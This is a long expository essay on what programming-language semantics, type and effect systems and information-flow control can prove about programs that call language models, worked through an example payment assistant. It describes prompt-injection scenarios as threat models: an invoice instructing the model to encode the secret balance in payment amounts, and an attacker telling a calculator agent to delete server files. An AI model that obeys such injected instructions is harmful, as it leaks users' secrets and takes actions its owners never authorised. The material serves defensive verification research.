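# What programming-language semantics can and cannot prove about programs that call a language model

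## A program that calls a model and the kinds of claim one can prove about it

Programming-language semantics is the branch of computer science that gives programs a mathematical meaning. With that meaning, one can prove from a program's text that it never does a certain thing on any input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries.

In a *model call*, a program sends text to a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of writing to produce likely continuations, and continues with the response. The *calling program* is the ordinary code around this step, which builds the prompt, reads the response and runs tools such as a payment service. The programmer does not control the response and cannot work it out from the source code. Semantics usually treats a component like the model as an *oracle*, specifying which answers it may return but not how it produces them.

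Some claims about a program that calls a model hold whatever the model returns. Some hold only under an assumption about the model, and the semantics cannot express others. One small program can show the difference.

### The payment assistant

The program reads an emailed invoice, calls a model to get the payee and the amount, and makes the payment if the model's answer passes a check.

```
prompt := instructions + email
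repeat at most 3 times:
    reply := call(prompt)
    (payee, amount, reason) := parse(reply)    -- if this fails, next attempt
    if payee is on the approved list and 0 < amount ≤ 500:
        pay(payee, amount)
        tell_user(reason, balance)
        stop
tell_user("No payment made.", balance)
```

Anyone can send an email, so its text is untrusted. It may contain instructions aimed at the model, an attack called prompt injection. The model returns the explanation for the user in the same reply as the payee and the amount, so the program doesn't need another call to get it. The program also reads the account balance, which is secret, and adds it to the message the user receives.

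Here are five things the owner of the account might want to know.

- **A.** No payment goes to a payee off the list or exceeds 500.
- **B.** The program makes at most three model calls.
- **C.** The account balance does not affect what outsiders receive. (Outsiders are the payees and the senders of invoices. Suppose also that the bank allows overdrafts, since a refused payment would already tell the payee something about the balance.)
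- **D.** With probability at least 0.95, the program makes the payment that the invoice warrants.
- **E.** The explanation is true.

### One evaluation rule and three readings of it

An *operational semantics* describes a run as a series of small steps between configurations. A configuration has two parts: the code still to run and the current contents of memory. Each construct of the language has a rule, with the condition for the step above a line and the step itself below. For the model call the rule looks like this:

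```
              r is a possible response to p
------------------------------------------------------------
⟨ x := call(p); rest,  m ⟩   →   ⟨ rest,  m with x set to r ⟩
```

If the program's next step is to call the model with prompt p, and r is a possible response to p, then the program can continue with r stored in x. The rules for tests, loops and assignments are the ordinary ones. Everything the semantics assumes about the model is contained in the definition of "possible response", and papers define it in three ways.

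On the *any-response reading*, every string is a possible response to every prompt, so one configuration has many successors. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, already allowed an assignment to have several possible values and let the program pick an arbitrary one. Laurent and Platzer (2025), in *A Modular Foundation for Building LLM-Enabled Software*, apply the same technique to model calls. Their programs unfold into a tree with one branch for each possible answer and a failure leaf wherever an answer violates a check. They want the tree so that a search algorithm can explore it with a model's help, but it also lists everything that could happen.

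*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) reaches the any-response reading in a different way. Each configuration carries a sequence ω of responses, fixed in advance, and each consultation removes the first one, so ω determines the whole run. The theorems hold for every such sequence, which can include model replies, random numbers, clock times, human decisions and the order in which competing agents get their turn.

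The *fixed-function reading* replaces the condition with r = f(p), for some function f that need not be known. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) model the language model as an arbitrary computable function that takes a prompt, a set of available definitions and a depth limit, and returns code. If the code passes the type checker, it runs; otherwise, the call returns a failure marker. They leave out the randomness of real models because the properties they study do not depend on it, and suggest storing and reusing earlier answers where a program needs determinism. In *λ_A*, a calculus for composing agents, Liu (2026) considers only temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random sampling, and treats each call as returning a single string.

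The payment assistant sends the same prompt on every attempt. If the response depends on the prompt alone, an answer that fails the check will come back on every retry, so the retry loop is useless. One could then prove that the assistant never pays after a failed first attempt. That statement is false on the any-response reading, and false of any deployed model that answers the same prompt differently the next time. A proof that relies on f giving equal answers to equal prompts therefore rests on an assumption about the model, even though f is arbitrary.

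The *distribution reading* attaches a probability to each response. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, do this for LLMbda, a small programming language with model calls built in. Their rule applies when r has some probability p > 0 given the conversation so far. It multiplies p into a running weight for the run and adds r to a list of sampled responses. To find the probability of a final result, one sums the weights of all the lists that lead to it. (The total can fall short of one, because some runs may never finish.)

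The probabilities of single responses don't determine how several responses are related, so this reading usually comes with a further assumption. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), for instance, defines a stochastic oracle as one that maps each query to a random variable with value 0 or 1 and gives independent responses, "including responses to repeated instances of the same query". That clause matters a lot for a program that retries a query, because the chance that every attempt fails depends on whether the responses are independent.

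These readings are closely related, because a random model is equivalent to a random choice among fixed ones. Here a fixed model is a function that receives the number of the call along with the conversation, so a repeated prompt may get a new answer. Garby and colleagues imagine drawing such a function at random, with each entry chosen independently according to the model's own probabilities, and then running the program with no randomness left in it. They prove that if the probabilities of the responses add up to one, the outcomes have exactly the distribution that their weighted rule assigns. They trace the technique of passing a program its undetermined choices as an ordinary argument to Burton's "pseudo-data".

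### Claims about a single run

A *trace* is the sequence of observable actions in one run. For the payment assistant, these are model calls, payments and messages to the user. The choice of which actions to record limits which claims one can state. Zhou and colleagues record only tool calls with an observable side effect. That would be enough for claim A, but claim B also needs model calls in the trace because it counts them.

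Lamport divided the properties that a correctness proof must establish into two kinds. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* states that something must happen. The older theory of sequential programs had a version of each: a program never stops with a wrong result, and it eventually stops. Lamport later recalled that few multiprocess algorithms were supposed to stop, so both notions had to become more general.

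The exact definitions now in use come largely from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated for ever if the program ends, and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its runs lie in the set. Write σᵢ for the first i states of a run σ. Then P is a safety property if

```
for every σ not in P there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ is not in P.
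```

P is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at an identifiable point, after which nothing can repair the violation. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β with αβ in P, so it is never too late to satisfy P. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the user gets exactly one message" combines the safety property "the user never gets a second message" with the liveness property "the user eventually gets a message".

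Claims A and B are both safety properties. A payment of 600 breaks A when it leaves the account, even if it is later refunded. The fourth model call breaks B. Lamport used invariants to prove such claims. One attaches an assertion to each point of the program, then checks that the assertions hold at the start and that every step preserves them. For B, let n be the number of calls so far. It starts at zero, only the call raises it, and the loop reaches the call only while n is below three, so n never exceeds three. For A, the assertion just before `pay` is that the payee is on the list and the amount lies between 0 and 500. It holds because the program can reach that point only by passing the test.

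Neither argument depends on what the model returned, or on whether `parse` works properly. A parser that misreads the reply may produce the wrong payment, but that payment has still gone through the check. The proof does require that `pay` receives the same values that the test examined. If the programmer tested the parsed amount but passed the original text to the bank, a reply of "1.000" could pass the test as one and be paid as a thousand.

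"The user eventually gets a message" is a liveness property, and it does depend on the model. If a call never returns, no message arrives, although an observer can't be sure at any finite time that none will. Liu proves that a loop with bound n ends after at most n rounds "assuming each oracle call (lam and tool) terminates", where lam is the calculus's name for the model call. Claim B doesn't need this assumption, because a program that waits forever on its second call never makes a fourth. Liu's proof also assumes that the body of a loop invokes the loop again at most once per round. The payment assistant's loop satisfies this, but the typing rules also allow a body that invokes the loop twice, in which case n bounds the depth of the loop but not the number of calls. With n = 3, such a body could go through seven rounds and make seven model calls.

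### The lemma on response sequences

The invariant proofs establish A and B on the any-response reading. Real models are random, their responses may depend on everything they have received so far, and an attacker who writes the email may have considerable influence over those responses. The following lemma shows that claims of this type, once proved on the any-response reading, still hold under these conditions.

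> **Lemma.** Let S be a safety property. If all runs of the calling program lie in S for every sequence of responses, then they all lie in S whichever model supplies the responses, even a random, adaptive or hostile one.

*Proof.* Take a run with such a model and write down the responses r₁, r₂, … in the order in which they arrived. Run the calling program again on the same inputs, and feed it this list. The calling program sees the model only through its responses, so it takes the same steps and produces the same trace. That trace belongs to a response sequence, and by hypothesis it lies in S. If the model stopped answering partway, extend the list with arbitrary responses. The extended run lies in S, so its beginning cannot contain a violation, because no continuation could have repaired one. ∎

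Even when the model is random, no run violates S, so there is no probability of a violation to estimate. The lemma also applies in the other direction, so if a tester finds a single string that makes the assistant pay 600, the fault is in the calling program, and a better model would only hide it.

Most of the work goes into making the hypothesis true of an actual system. The model must be able to act only through its responses, which isn't the case if the company hosting it also lets it run tools of its own. "Every response" has to include the empty string, error messages and text a million characters long. The proof must also cover every possible email and any other outside input. The approved list has to stay fixed, or change only in ways that the proof covers. Claim A would still be true if a persuasive explanation led the user to add a fraudulent payee.

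Sterling gives a published theorem of this form for agents that share some state, such as a budget. Suppose the budget is $100,000, and one agent may spend $45,000 and another $60,000. Each purchase is acceptable by itself, but if the agents act independently, they can overspend together. (Two copies of the payment assistant could likewise exceed a limit on total spending, but this would not affect claim A, which concerns each payment separately.) In Sterling's architecture, Agentic Redux, agents can only propose changes. A central component computes the state that a proposal would produce, checks it against a list of invariants, and adopts it only if every check passes. The theorem is that if the initial state satisfies the invariants, every reachable state does too, for every well-typed client program and every oracle sequence ω.

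The proof is by induction over steps, and it is short because only one rule of the semantics changes the shared state. It also requires that the central component read nothing from ω. If a second model judged the proposals, as in the designs Sterling criticises, its judgement would be another arbitrary response and the induction would fail. Sterling states that the system will enforce a badly written invariant just as it would a good one, and that the theorem does not cover the secrecy of the audit log or the surrounding software that records outside signals, and leaves liveness for other work.

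### Claims that compare runs

Claim C is different, because no single trace can violate it. Suppose the assistant pays an approved plumber 40. Whether the balance affected that payment depends on what the assistant would have done in another run with a different balance. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines such claims in general. A property of single runs is a set of traces, whereas a *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of traces. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all the system's traces is one of those sets. A hyperproperty is called 2-safety if two finite traces are enough to refute it. Here, *two-run property* means any claim that compares runs in this way.

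The lemma does not extend to two-run properties in general, as a small example from Clarkson and Schneider shows. A system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h, and nothing determines which. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is, so they do not depend on the secret. A second system always outputs h. Each of its runs is also a run of the first system, but its output reveals the secret. Removing runs from a system can never break a property of single runs, but it can break a property of the whole set of runs, and replacing "any response" with one particular model removes runs.

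The same thing can happen to the payment assistant. Suppose the programmer adds the balance to the prompt so that the explanation can mention how much money is left. On the any-response reading, the same payments are still possible for every balance, namely any amount up to 500 to any approved payee. An approved supplier then sends an invoice saying that the amount due is the last two digits of the customer's balance. If the model complies, each payment reveals part of the secret balance while still satisfying claim A.

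A stricter version of C requires any two runs with the same public inputs to look the same to outsiders. Clarkson and Schneider call this observational determinism, and a program that satisfies it still does when some of its runs are removed. But on the any-response reading, even the original program violates it, because two different responses to one email lead to two different payments. Only the weaker version of C is therefore true on that reading, and it does not carry over to real models.

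The proof holds the model fixed while the balance changes. It compares two runs of the original program with the same email and approved list but different balances. In both runs, the same function of call number and conversation determines the model's responses. The balance is not in the prompt, so the first prompts are the same, and so are the first responses. The checks then give the same results, and the argument repeats for the second and third attempts. Outsiders therefore receive the same payment in both runs, or none in either. Since this holds for every such function, it also holds for one drawn at random, so the distribution of payments is the same for both balances. If the prompt included the balance, the first prompts would differ and the argument would fail. Noninterference theorems extend this kind of reasoning from one program to every program in a language.

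Unlike A and B, this claim requires assuming that the model's behaviour is connected to the balance only through the prompt. The proof does not cover a host that has learned the balance from another source.

### Where the five claims stand

| Claim | Kind of claim | Provisional verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A. List and limit | Safety, single trace | Holds for every response |
| B. At most three calls | Safety, single trace | Holds for every response |
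| C. Balance stays secret | Two-run property | Holds if the balance stays out of the prompt and the same model answers both runs |
| D. Right payment with probability 0.95 | Probability over all runs | Depends on assumed figures for the model |
| E. Explanation is true | Relation between a text and the facts | Mostly not expressible in the program's semantics |

Claim D resembles an example that Clarkson and Schneider use, a limit on the mean response time over all runs of a system. One wrong payment does not refute D, just as one slow run does not refute that limit. D cannot hold regardless of what the model returns, because a model that always names a payee off the list would reduce the probability of a right payment to zero. A proof of D therefore has to start from probabilities for the model's responses. Suppose a single response is right with probability 0.90, wrong but acceptable to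 the check with probability 0.04, and rejected with probability 0.06. If attempts are independent, the assistant makes the right payment with probability 0.90 × (1 + 0.06 + 0.06²), or about 0.957, and D is true. If every retry returns the same rejected response, the probability stays at 0.90 and D is false, even though the program and the probabilities for a single call are the same. Somebody also has to settle which payment an invoice "warrants" before anyone can measure the 0.90.

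Part of claim E can be proved. If the program itself writes "Paid 40 to the plumber" from the values it passed to `pay`, that sentence will match the trace for every response. The truth of the `reason` field cannot be proved this way. Suppose the field reads "this is the invoice for last week's repair, and the amount agrees with the quote". The trace contains this sentence only as a string, with no record of whether there was a repair or a quote. A semantics that describes the model only by its possible responses also cannot represent what led the model to choose that payee.

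## Type and effect systems: proofs about which actions a program can take

The proofs of claims A and B went through the payment assistant line by line. A type checker does comparable work automatically for every program in its language. A *type* describes the values that an expression can produce, such as whole numbers or strings. The checker rejects a program that uses a value where its type does not fit, and it does this before the program runs and so before any model has answered. In most languages, though, types describe only results, so a function that takes an invoice and returns a number has the same type whether or not it also pays somebody.

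### Types that record actions

Lucassen (1987), in *Types and Effects*, proposed languages in which every expression has both a type and an *effect*, which describes what the expression does besides producing its value. In early systems, effects mostly described reading and writing memory. For example, Talpin and Jouvelot, in *Polymorphic type, region and effect inference*, use types to describe the structure of values and effects to describe what expressions do to memory. Lucassen and Gifford (1988), in *Polymorphic Effect Systems*, let effects vary with their context, so that a function that applies another function to each item of a list takes on the other function's effect. Much of the later work used effects only inside the compiler, as *Remarks on Algebraic Reconstruction of Types and Effects* (2026) recounts, although Jouvelot and Gifford's early language had let programmers write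 them.

A common notation is e : t ! ε, which means that e produces a value of type t and performs no actions outside the set ε. An effect system comes with a soundness theorem: if e : t ! ε, then every action in every trace of e belongs to ε. The set may be too large, because the checker also counts a payment in a branch that never runs, but it cannot be too small. For a model call the rule could be:

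```
        p : String
---------------------------
call(p) : String ! {model}
```

This rule does not depend on which string the model returns, so a soundness proof that uses it covers every response. If the function that formats the message for the user has the empty effect, it cannot make a payment, even if the model's explanation contains instructions to do so.

Moggi's *Computational lambda calculus and monads* distinguishes values from computations mathematically. For each type A, there is a type TA of computations that yield an A. A map η turns a value into the computation that just returns it, and a map μ flattens a computation that yields another computation into a single one, so that steps can follow each other. If T and these maps satisfy certain equations, they form a *monad*. The readings of a model call correspond to different choices of T. TA consists of sets of possible results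 on the any-response reading, probability distributions over results on the distribution reading, and functions from the unknown f to a result on the fixed-function reading.

Haskell uses a monad, `IO`, to mark in an expression's type that it may have side effects. An expression of type `Int` computes an integer without side effects, while one of type `IO Int` may read files or use the network before returning an integer.

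### Model calls as operations with handlers

`IO` does not distinguish between different actions. Plotkin and Power's algebraic approach represents each action as a named *operation*, and Plotkin and Pretnar added *handlers*, pieces of code that determine what the operations do. Bauer and Pretnar based their language Eff on this approach and describe it in *Programming with algebraic effects and handlers*.

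Wang (2025), in *Composable Effect Handling for Programming LLM-integrated Scripts*, applies the idea to programs that use language models. The program performs an operation such as `complete(prompt)`, and the handlers around it form a stack. The runtime passes the operation to the topmost handler that has a clause for it, runs that clause under the handlers further down, and returns the result to the program. For the payment assistant, one could write any of these:

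```
live:    call(p)  ↦  send p to the provider and return its answer
replay:  call(p)  ↦  return the next entry of a recorded list
stub:    call(p)  ↦  return "plumber, 40, repair"
```

The assistant's own code stays the same under every handler. Wang does this with a live handler and a replay handler. The replay handler is an executable version of Sterling's response sequence ω, and the stub is a constant function f. A test with the stub therefore exercises the same calling program that later runs with the live model, and a proof that covers every response applies to both the test and the live run.

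An effect like {model} specifies an operation's name but not how its handler behaves. *Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution* (2026) criticizes standard algebraic effect systems for this. Its own system accepts a handler only with a proof that every program run under it is safe.

The gap matters for claim B. Basis Research's *LLM Interface*, the documentation for a Python library of this kind, includes a retry handler. If such a handler tries each request up to three times, the assistant still performs at most three `call` operations, as the invariant proof showed, but the provider may receive nine requests. B is then true of operations but false of requests, which are what the provider bills for.

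A handler can also resume the program more than once. Wang's appendix sketches a backtracking handler that continues with one answer and, if that fails, goes back and continues with another. *Programming Large Language Models with Algebraic Effect Handlers and the Selection Monad* (Tan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents Pangolin, a language that treats model interactions as algebraic effects and selects among the possible results by a metric computed later in the program. The selection monad consists of functions that choose an option based on the loss each option would lead to. Plotkin and Xie's *Handling the Selection Monad (Full Version)* (2025) extends handlers so that programmers can write this choice themselves.

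To compare answers by their consequences, a system must run the rest of the program for each answer, or at least estimate what it would do. If the rest of the program contains `pay`, the system must hold payments back until it has chosen an answer. Otherwise, an assistant that pays at most once on every response sequence could pay once for each candidate answer, violating "at most one payment". The lemma on response sequences does not rule this out, because it assumes that each call returns only once. Claim A would still hold, because the check comes before `pay` in every continuation.

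*Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (Cheng, Weber and colleagues, 2025) reverses the arrangement. In its system, Nightjar, the model issues operations while it works through a prompt, and handlers in the surrounding Python program carry them out. These operations include reading or assigning a variable, changing an object in memory, and jumping to a label such as the end of a loop. The handler then either resumes the prompt or cancels it. If these operations were unrestricted, a model inside the payment assistant could add a payee to the approved list or reset the loop counter, so proofs of A and B would need handlers that block those changes.

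### Checking code that the model writes

The payment assistant asks its model for a payee and an amount. Many agents instead ask for code and run it, which lets the model do far more. Zhou and colleagues' language-based agent control runs such code only if it passes a type check. In its Haskell implementation, ELBA, the `agent` function returns a value of whatever type the surrounding code expects. If the model's program does not have this type, ELBA sends the model the error message and prompts it again.

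In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a calculator expects a result of type `Int`. An attacker asks it to delete all files on the server and then compute the factorial of 5. The model may well write a program that does this, but the type checker rejects the program because the deletion command has an `IO` type, and so does any program that runs it.

Another example permits some effects, but a literature assistant may write only bibliography entries that come from the DBLP database. Its programs have the type `BibIO ()`, which provides operations to search the database, fetch an entry and append an entry to a file. Fetching returns a value of type `Trusted Bib`, the only type that appending accepts. Only the library can construct such a value, so the generated code can sort and filter entries but cannot create new ones.

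The general theorem compares a host language L with L_agent, which is L plus a construct agent_t^n, where t is the expected type and n limits how deeply generated programs may call further agents. The oracle O_t is an arbitrary computable function, as in the fixed-function reading.

```
  O_t(n, defs, prompt) = e        e has type t, given defs
-----------------------------------------------------------
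  ⟨ agent_t^(n+1) defs prompt,  κ ⟩   →   ⟨ Some(e),  κ ⟩
```

κ stands for the rest of the state, such as memory. In all other cases the call returns `Nothing`. The model's answer therefore enters the program as code of a known type or not at all.

Let P be a condition that a set of traces can meet or fail. Zhou and colleagues call P a *type system property* for t if every L program of type t has a trace set that meets it. For `BibIO ()`, P could be "every append in every trace writes an entry from DBLP". The theorem is that every type system property of L is also a type system property of L_agent.

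To prove it, Zhou and colleagues turn a program with agent calls into one without them. They define terms of L by recursion on the depth:

```
a_t^0      defs prompt  =  Nothing
a_t^(n+1)  defs prompt  =  eval_t( e with each agent_s^m replaced by a_s^m )   if e has type t
                        =  Nothing                                             otherwise
                           where e = o_t(n, defs, prompt)
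```

Here o_t is an implementation of the oracle in L, and eval_t checks a piece of code and evaluates it. By assumption, every agent call in e has m ≤ n, so the recursion uses only terms already defined. Making the same replacement in the original program gives a program of L with the same type. Its traces are also the same, by induction on n. At depth zero both versions return `Nothing`. At depth n+1 both get the same code from the oracle, and the induction hypothesis covers any agent calls inside that code. Since the new program belongs to L, P holds of its traces, and therefore of the original program's traces.

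The argument uses no facts about files or bibliographies. It carries over whatever the host language's types already guarantee. Because P is a predicate on sets of traces, these guarantees can include properties that relate two runs of a program.

The step in which both versions get the same code requires the oracle to be a function. Without this assumption, some type system properties can fail in L_agent. For example, suppose L is deterministic and its programs receive no outside input. Every program then has exactly one trace, so "there is at most one trace" is a type system property, and the theorem extends it to L_agent. If the model samples its answers, the same program can have many traces and the property fails. Storing earlier answers, as Zhou and colleagues propose, helps only if the answers are kept after the run ends.

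There is a more direct argument for a claim about single actions, such as the one about DBLP. For every `e` that passes the check, `Some(e)` has the same type as the agent call it replaces. Each step therefore keeps the program well typed, whatever code the model returns. If the host language's soundness proof proceeds step by step, it extends to random and hostile models.

The depth bound n makes the recursion in the proof well founded. A safety property could be proved without the bound, because any violation occurs after finitely many steps, which reach only a finite depth. But n does not limit the number of model calls, so setting it to 3 does not establish claim B. A generated program can apply an agent to every item of a list, and each of these agents can do the same. Rejected code adds further requests. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, an agent call needed 0.1 retries on average and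 three at most.

The decision to record only tool calls in traces is harder to defend. The calculator has a type that forbids all effects, yet every use of it sends text to whoever hosts the model. In the semantics this is not an event. Suppose a programmer adds the following to the payment assistant:

```
agent defs ("Is this balance unusually low? " ++ show balance) :: Bool
```

The expression has an effect-free type, so it can appear even where the policy forbids all output, yet it discloses the balance to the provider. The theorem remains true because no trace records the disclosure. This may be acceptable to someone who already trusts the provider with the account, but if the provider counts as an outsider, the prompt is an output and the expression's type should show it.

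Other designs do treat a model call as an effect. In *Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution*, a program with an empty set of capabilities can emit only monitoring messages and cannot call a model. *LLMEffect* (2026), a type and effect system for programs that use model services, attaches security labels to the data that flows into a call. Liu sketches an extension of λ_A in which a call to the model θ has the effect llm(θ). This would be less convenient, since the calculator could no longer have the plain type `Int` or be used wherever an integer can.

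The theorem also assumes that the host language has the required property. Standard Haskell includes functions such as `unsafePerformIO` that hide effects from the types, so generated code has to stay within Safe Haskell, a subset without them. The theorem covers only code written in the language, so Zhou and colleagues want developers to write the surrounding control flow and retry logic in it too. Existing agents are often split among configuration files, Python code and environment variables. Liu examined 50 errors that a checker had reported in agents' configuration files and found that 23 were false alarms, because Python code or an environment variable supplied the missing setting.

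### Capabilities in types

Haskell's types distinguish effect-free code from other code by the monad the code runs in. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that tracks which *capabilities* a value can use. A capability is an ordinary program value, such as a file handle, that code cannot forge and must hold to perform an action. The model submits programs to TACIT in Scala 3, whose experimental capture checker records capabilities in types.

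The type `T^{x, y}` describes values of type `T` that may retain the capabilities x and y. The part in braces is the *capture set*. Like an effect, it may list more capabilities than the value retains, but it cannot omit any that the value does retain. If f is a file handle, the function `s => f.write(s)` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` means that it returns no useful value. A type with a plain arrow, such as `String -> Int`, has an empty capture set. A function of this type is *pure*, which means it can compute with its argument but cannot send it anywhere.

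TACIT uses this to protect secrets. It wraps them in a type `Classified`, whose `map` method applies a function to the content and wraps the result again. The method accepts only pure functions. Suppose the balance in the payment assistant is a `Classified[Int]` and `pay` requires a capability:

```
balance.map(b => b < 100)                         // accepted
balance.map(b => { pay(plumber, b % 100); b })    // rejected
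```

The function in the second line captures the capability to pay, so its type does not match the plain arrow type. Taking a value out of its wrapper requires a permission that the agent does not have. If the agent prints a classified value, it gets only a row of asterisks, while the user's terminal shows the content.

Capabilities can also expire. The function `requestFileSystem` creates a capability for one directory, passes it to a block of code and invalidates it when the block ends. If the block returns a function that uses the capability, the checker rejects the program, because the function's type would have to mention the capability and the block's result type cannot. `requestFileSystem` also needs a capability for input and output, so code inside `map` cannot open a file of its own.

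Full Scala offers several ways around these rules, so TACIT compiles all submitted code in *safe mode*. This mode forbids unchecked type casts and pattern matches, the unsafe features of the capability library, annotations that switch off checks, and runtime reflection. It requires capture checking, including for changes to memory, and explicit handling of null values. Code can use global objects and functions only if they are safe themselves. Library authors can mark a module as safe with the `@assumeSafe` annotation, but they are then responsible for proving that it is. Safe mode allows exceptions because running out of memory or dividing by zero can always raise one. TACIT catches them at run time and turns them into ordinary failure values, which a program can keep classified.

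Odersky and colleagues divide the system as follows, and treat the cloud model as a possible attacker.

| Trusted | Untrusted |
|---|---|
| The Scala 3 compiler, with capture checking and safe mode | The cloud-hosted model that drives the agent |
| The capability library | The agent's own code and setup |
| The runtime that executes checked code | All code that the agent submits |
| An optional local model for classified text | Files under classified directories, web pages, tool outputs and other outside content |

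A language model thus belongs to the trusted base, although the guarantee doesn't depend on its accuracy. Programs call the local model through a function `chat`, which has a pure type, so code inside `map` can pass it a secret. The types ensure that `chat` uses no capabilities, but not that the service behind it discards the text it receives. If the service kept the text as context, its answer to a later, unclassified question could contain the secret. Odersky and colleagues rely on the infrastructure to prevent this. As with the Haskell calculator, a call that sends text to a model has an effect-free type, but here the recipient and the restrictions on it are specified in the threat model.

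The guarantee also doesn't cover timing. Code inside `map` can run longer for some secrets than for others, so an observer who measures the running time can learn something about the secret. The types do not constrain an external command once the agent has started it, so safety then depends on the list of commands the administrator has allowed.

### Bounded loops and their cost

Capture sets and effect sets determine which actions can occur, but not how often. Liu's calculus λ_A also bounds loops. A model call in λ_A has the type Str → Str, and Liu proves type safety, meaning that a well-typed agent either produces a value of its type or stops at a failed *guard*, a runtime test on an output. Liu models the call as deterministic, but the theorem does not depend on this assumption, because every string has type Str. For the same reason, the type does not restrict which string the model returns.

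A loop has the form fix_n e, where e is the body and n the bound:

```
fix_0 e v   →   v
fix_n e v   →   e (λx. fix_(n−1) e x) v        for n > 0
```

The body receives the current state v and a function that repeats the loop with a smaller bound. When the bound reaches zero, the loop returns its current state. A loop that ran out of rounds therefore returns the same type of value as one that finished, so the payment assistant would need a separate flag to determine when to report "No payment made".

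Liu's limit of n unfoldings, or rounds, holds only for bodies that invoke the next round at most once. The typing rule requires only that e have the type (τ → τ) → (τ → τ), and the following body has it:

```
e  =  λs. λx. s (s (call x))
```

This body calls the model once and then invokes the next round twice. Let U(n) be the number of unfoldings with a bound of n. Then U(0) = 0 and U(n) = 1 + 2U(n − 1), so U(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. A bound of 20 gives 1,048,575 unfoldings. The loop still ends if every call returns, because each nested round has a smaller bound.

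Liu uses this number to bound the cost at n times the cost of the most expensive call. For an agent with 20 steps and a model at $0.01 per call, the bound is $0.20, but with the body above the cost would be $10,485.75. The bound is too low even for ordinary agents, because its proof assumes one oracle call per round, while a typical round makes one call to the model and one to a tool. Liu's validation counts both and predicts at most 40 calls for a 20-step agent. That agent made 15, which is consistent with either count. Liu has checked the core theory in the proof assistant Coq, and the list of checked results includes termination but not the cost bound.

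A correct bound needs two more numbers. If a round makes at most k oracle calls and invokes the next round at most b times, the total number of calls is at most

```
k × (1 + b + b² + … + b^(n−1))
```

which is kn when b = 1. A type system can enforce b = 1 by giving s an *affine* type, whose values a program may use at most once. To turn calls into money, one also needs a ceiling on the price of a call. In Liu's agent loop each round adds its observations to the state, so the prompts grow longer and may cost more.

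### The payment assistant in types

To put claim A into types, a programmer can make an approved payment a type of its own:

```
check : Reply → Option Payment
pay   : Payment → PayIO ()
```

Only `check` can construct a `Payment`, and only if the payee is on the list and the amount is within the limit. `pay` accepts only a `Payment`, and `PayIO` offers no other way to move money. Every program that typechecks against this interface therefore satisfies A, including one the model has just written. The types also ensure that the program pays the amount it checked, which the earlier proof of A had to assume. The proof now depends on the library and the type checker, so the rest of the program can change without a new proof. However, a program could keep a `Payment` and use it after the payee has left the list. A capability that expires at the end of a block, as in TACIT, would prevent this.

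For claim B, the type must count calls. A set of actions can establish that a program makes no model calls, but not that it makes at most three. Counting is simple for the assistant's original loop, which makes one call per round and has one way to continue. For more general programs, the library could issue three tokens of an affine type and require one for each call. Zhou and colleagues mention linear types, a close relative, and resource analysis as possible extensions of their approach. The handler must then send exactly one request for each operation, or the number of tokens used will not match the number of requests billed.

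Payments may need tokens as well, because a model that writes its own program can call `pay` a hundred times, each time with an approved payee and an amount of 500 or less. The account can then lose up to 50,000 even though Claim A holds throughout.

None of these types determines which permitted payment the program makes. The type `Payment` contains both "40 to the plumber" and "500 to the supplier". If a malicious invoice causes the model to pick the payment to the supplier, the program's type and effect stay the same. A programmer can narrow the choice, for example with a version of `check` that accepts a payment only if the email came from the payee's address. An invoice from the plumber can then lead only to a payment to the plumber, but the model may still read 40 as 400.

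## Information flow: proofs that compare two runs

A payment can pass every type check and still reveal a secret, for instance if the amount is the last two digits of the customer's balance. Under Claim C, the balance does not affect what outsiders receive, which rules out such a payment. Proving Claim C requires comparing runs with different balances.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer gave the classic definition of such a claim in 1982, in *Security Policies and Security Models*. The simplest version applies to a program P that always finishes and makes no random choices. Call two memories low-equivalent, written m₁ =_L m₂, if they agree on all public variables. P satisfies *noninterference* if

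```
m₁ =_L m₂    implies    P(m₁) =_L P(m₂)
```

In other words, changing only the secrets never changes a public result.

Programs usually need more than two levels of secrecy. In Denning's lattice model of 1976, *labels* have an order ⊑, read "may flow to", and any two labels have a *join* ⊔, the lowest label that both may flow to. A value computed from two others gets the join of their labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a document's label is the set of people who may read it. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both, so the join is the intersection of the two sets.

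The same mathematics applies to trust. Trusted data may flow anywhere, but untrusted data may flow only to places that accept it. Noninterference here means that untrusted inputs do not affect trusted results. The payment assistant violates this by design, because it uses an email from outside to determine whom to pay. It therefore needs a controlled exception for trust, although it can keep the balance secret without one.

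### The refinement paradox

On the any-response reading, the definition has to allow many possible outcomes, and it can do this in two ways. Let ω be a sequence of responses and f a fixed model.

```
for all m₁ =_L m₂ and every ω₁ there is an ω₂ with   P(m₁, ω₁) =_L P(m₂, ω₂)    (possible outcomes)
for every f and all m₁ =_L m₂                        P(m₁, f)  =_L P(m₂, f)     (same model)
```

In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system may output 0, 1 or a secret bit h. This system satisfies the condition on possible outcomes, but a more definite version that always outputs h does not. Making a secure specification more definite can therefore make it insecure, which is known as the *refinement paradox*.

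The order of the quantifiers explains this. In the condition on possible outcomes, one chooses ω₂ after m₂, so the choice may depend on the secret. In the condition for the same model, one chooses f first, so its responses can depend on the secret only through its prompts. The proof of claim A works regardless of why the model gave a particular response, but the proof of claim C has to hold the model fixed while the balance changes.

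### Separate models for planning and reading

A model's response may depend on anything in its conversation, so the safe rule is to label the response with the join of all the labels in the conversation. But once an agent has read one untrusted email, all its later responses count as untrusted, and a policy that requires trusted decisions then blocks every payment.

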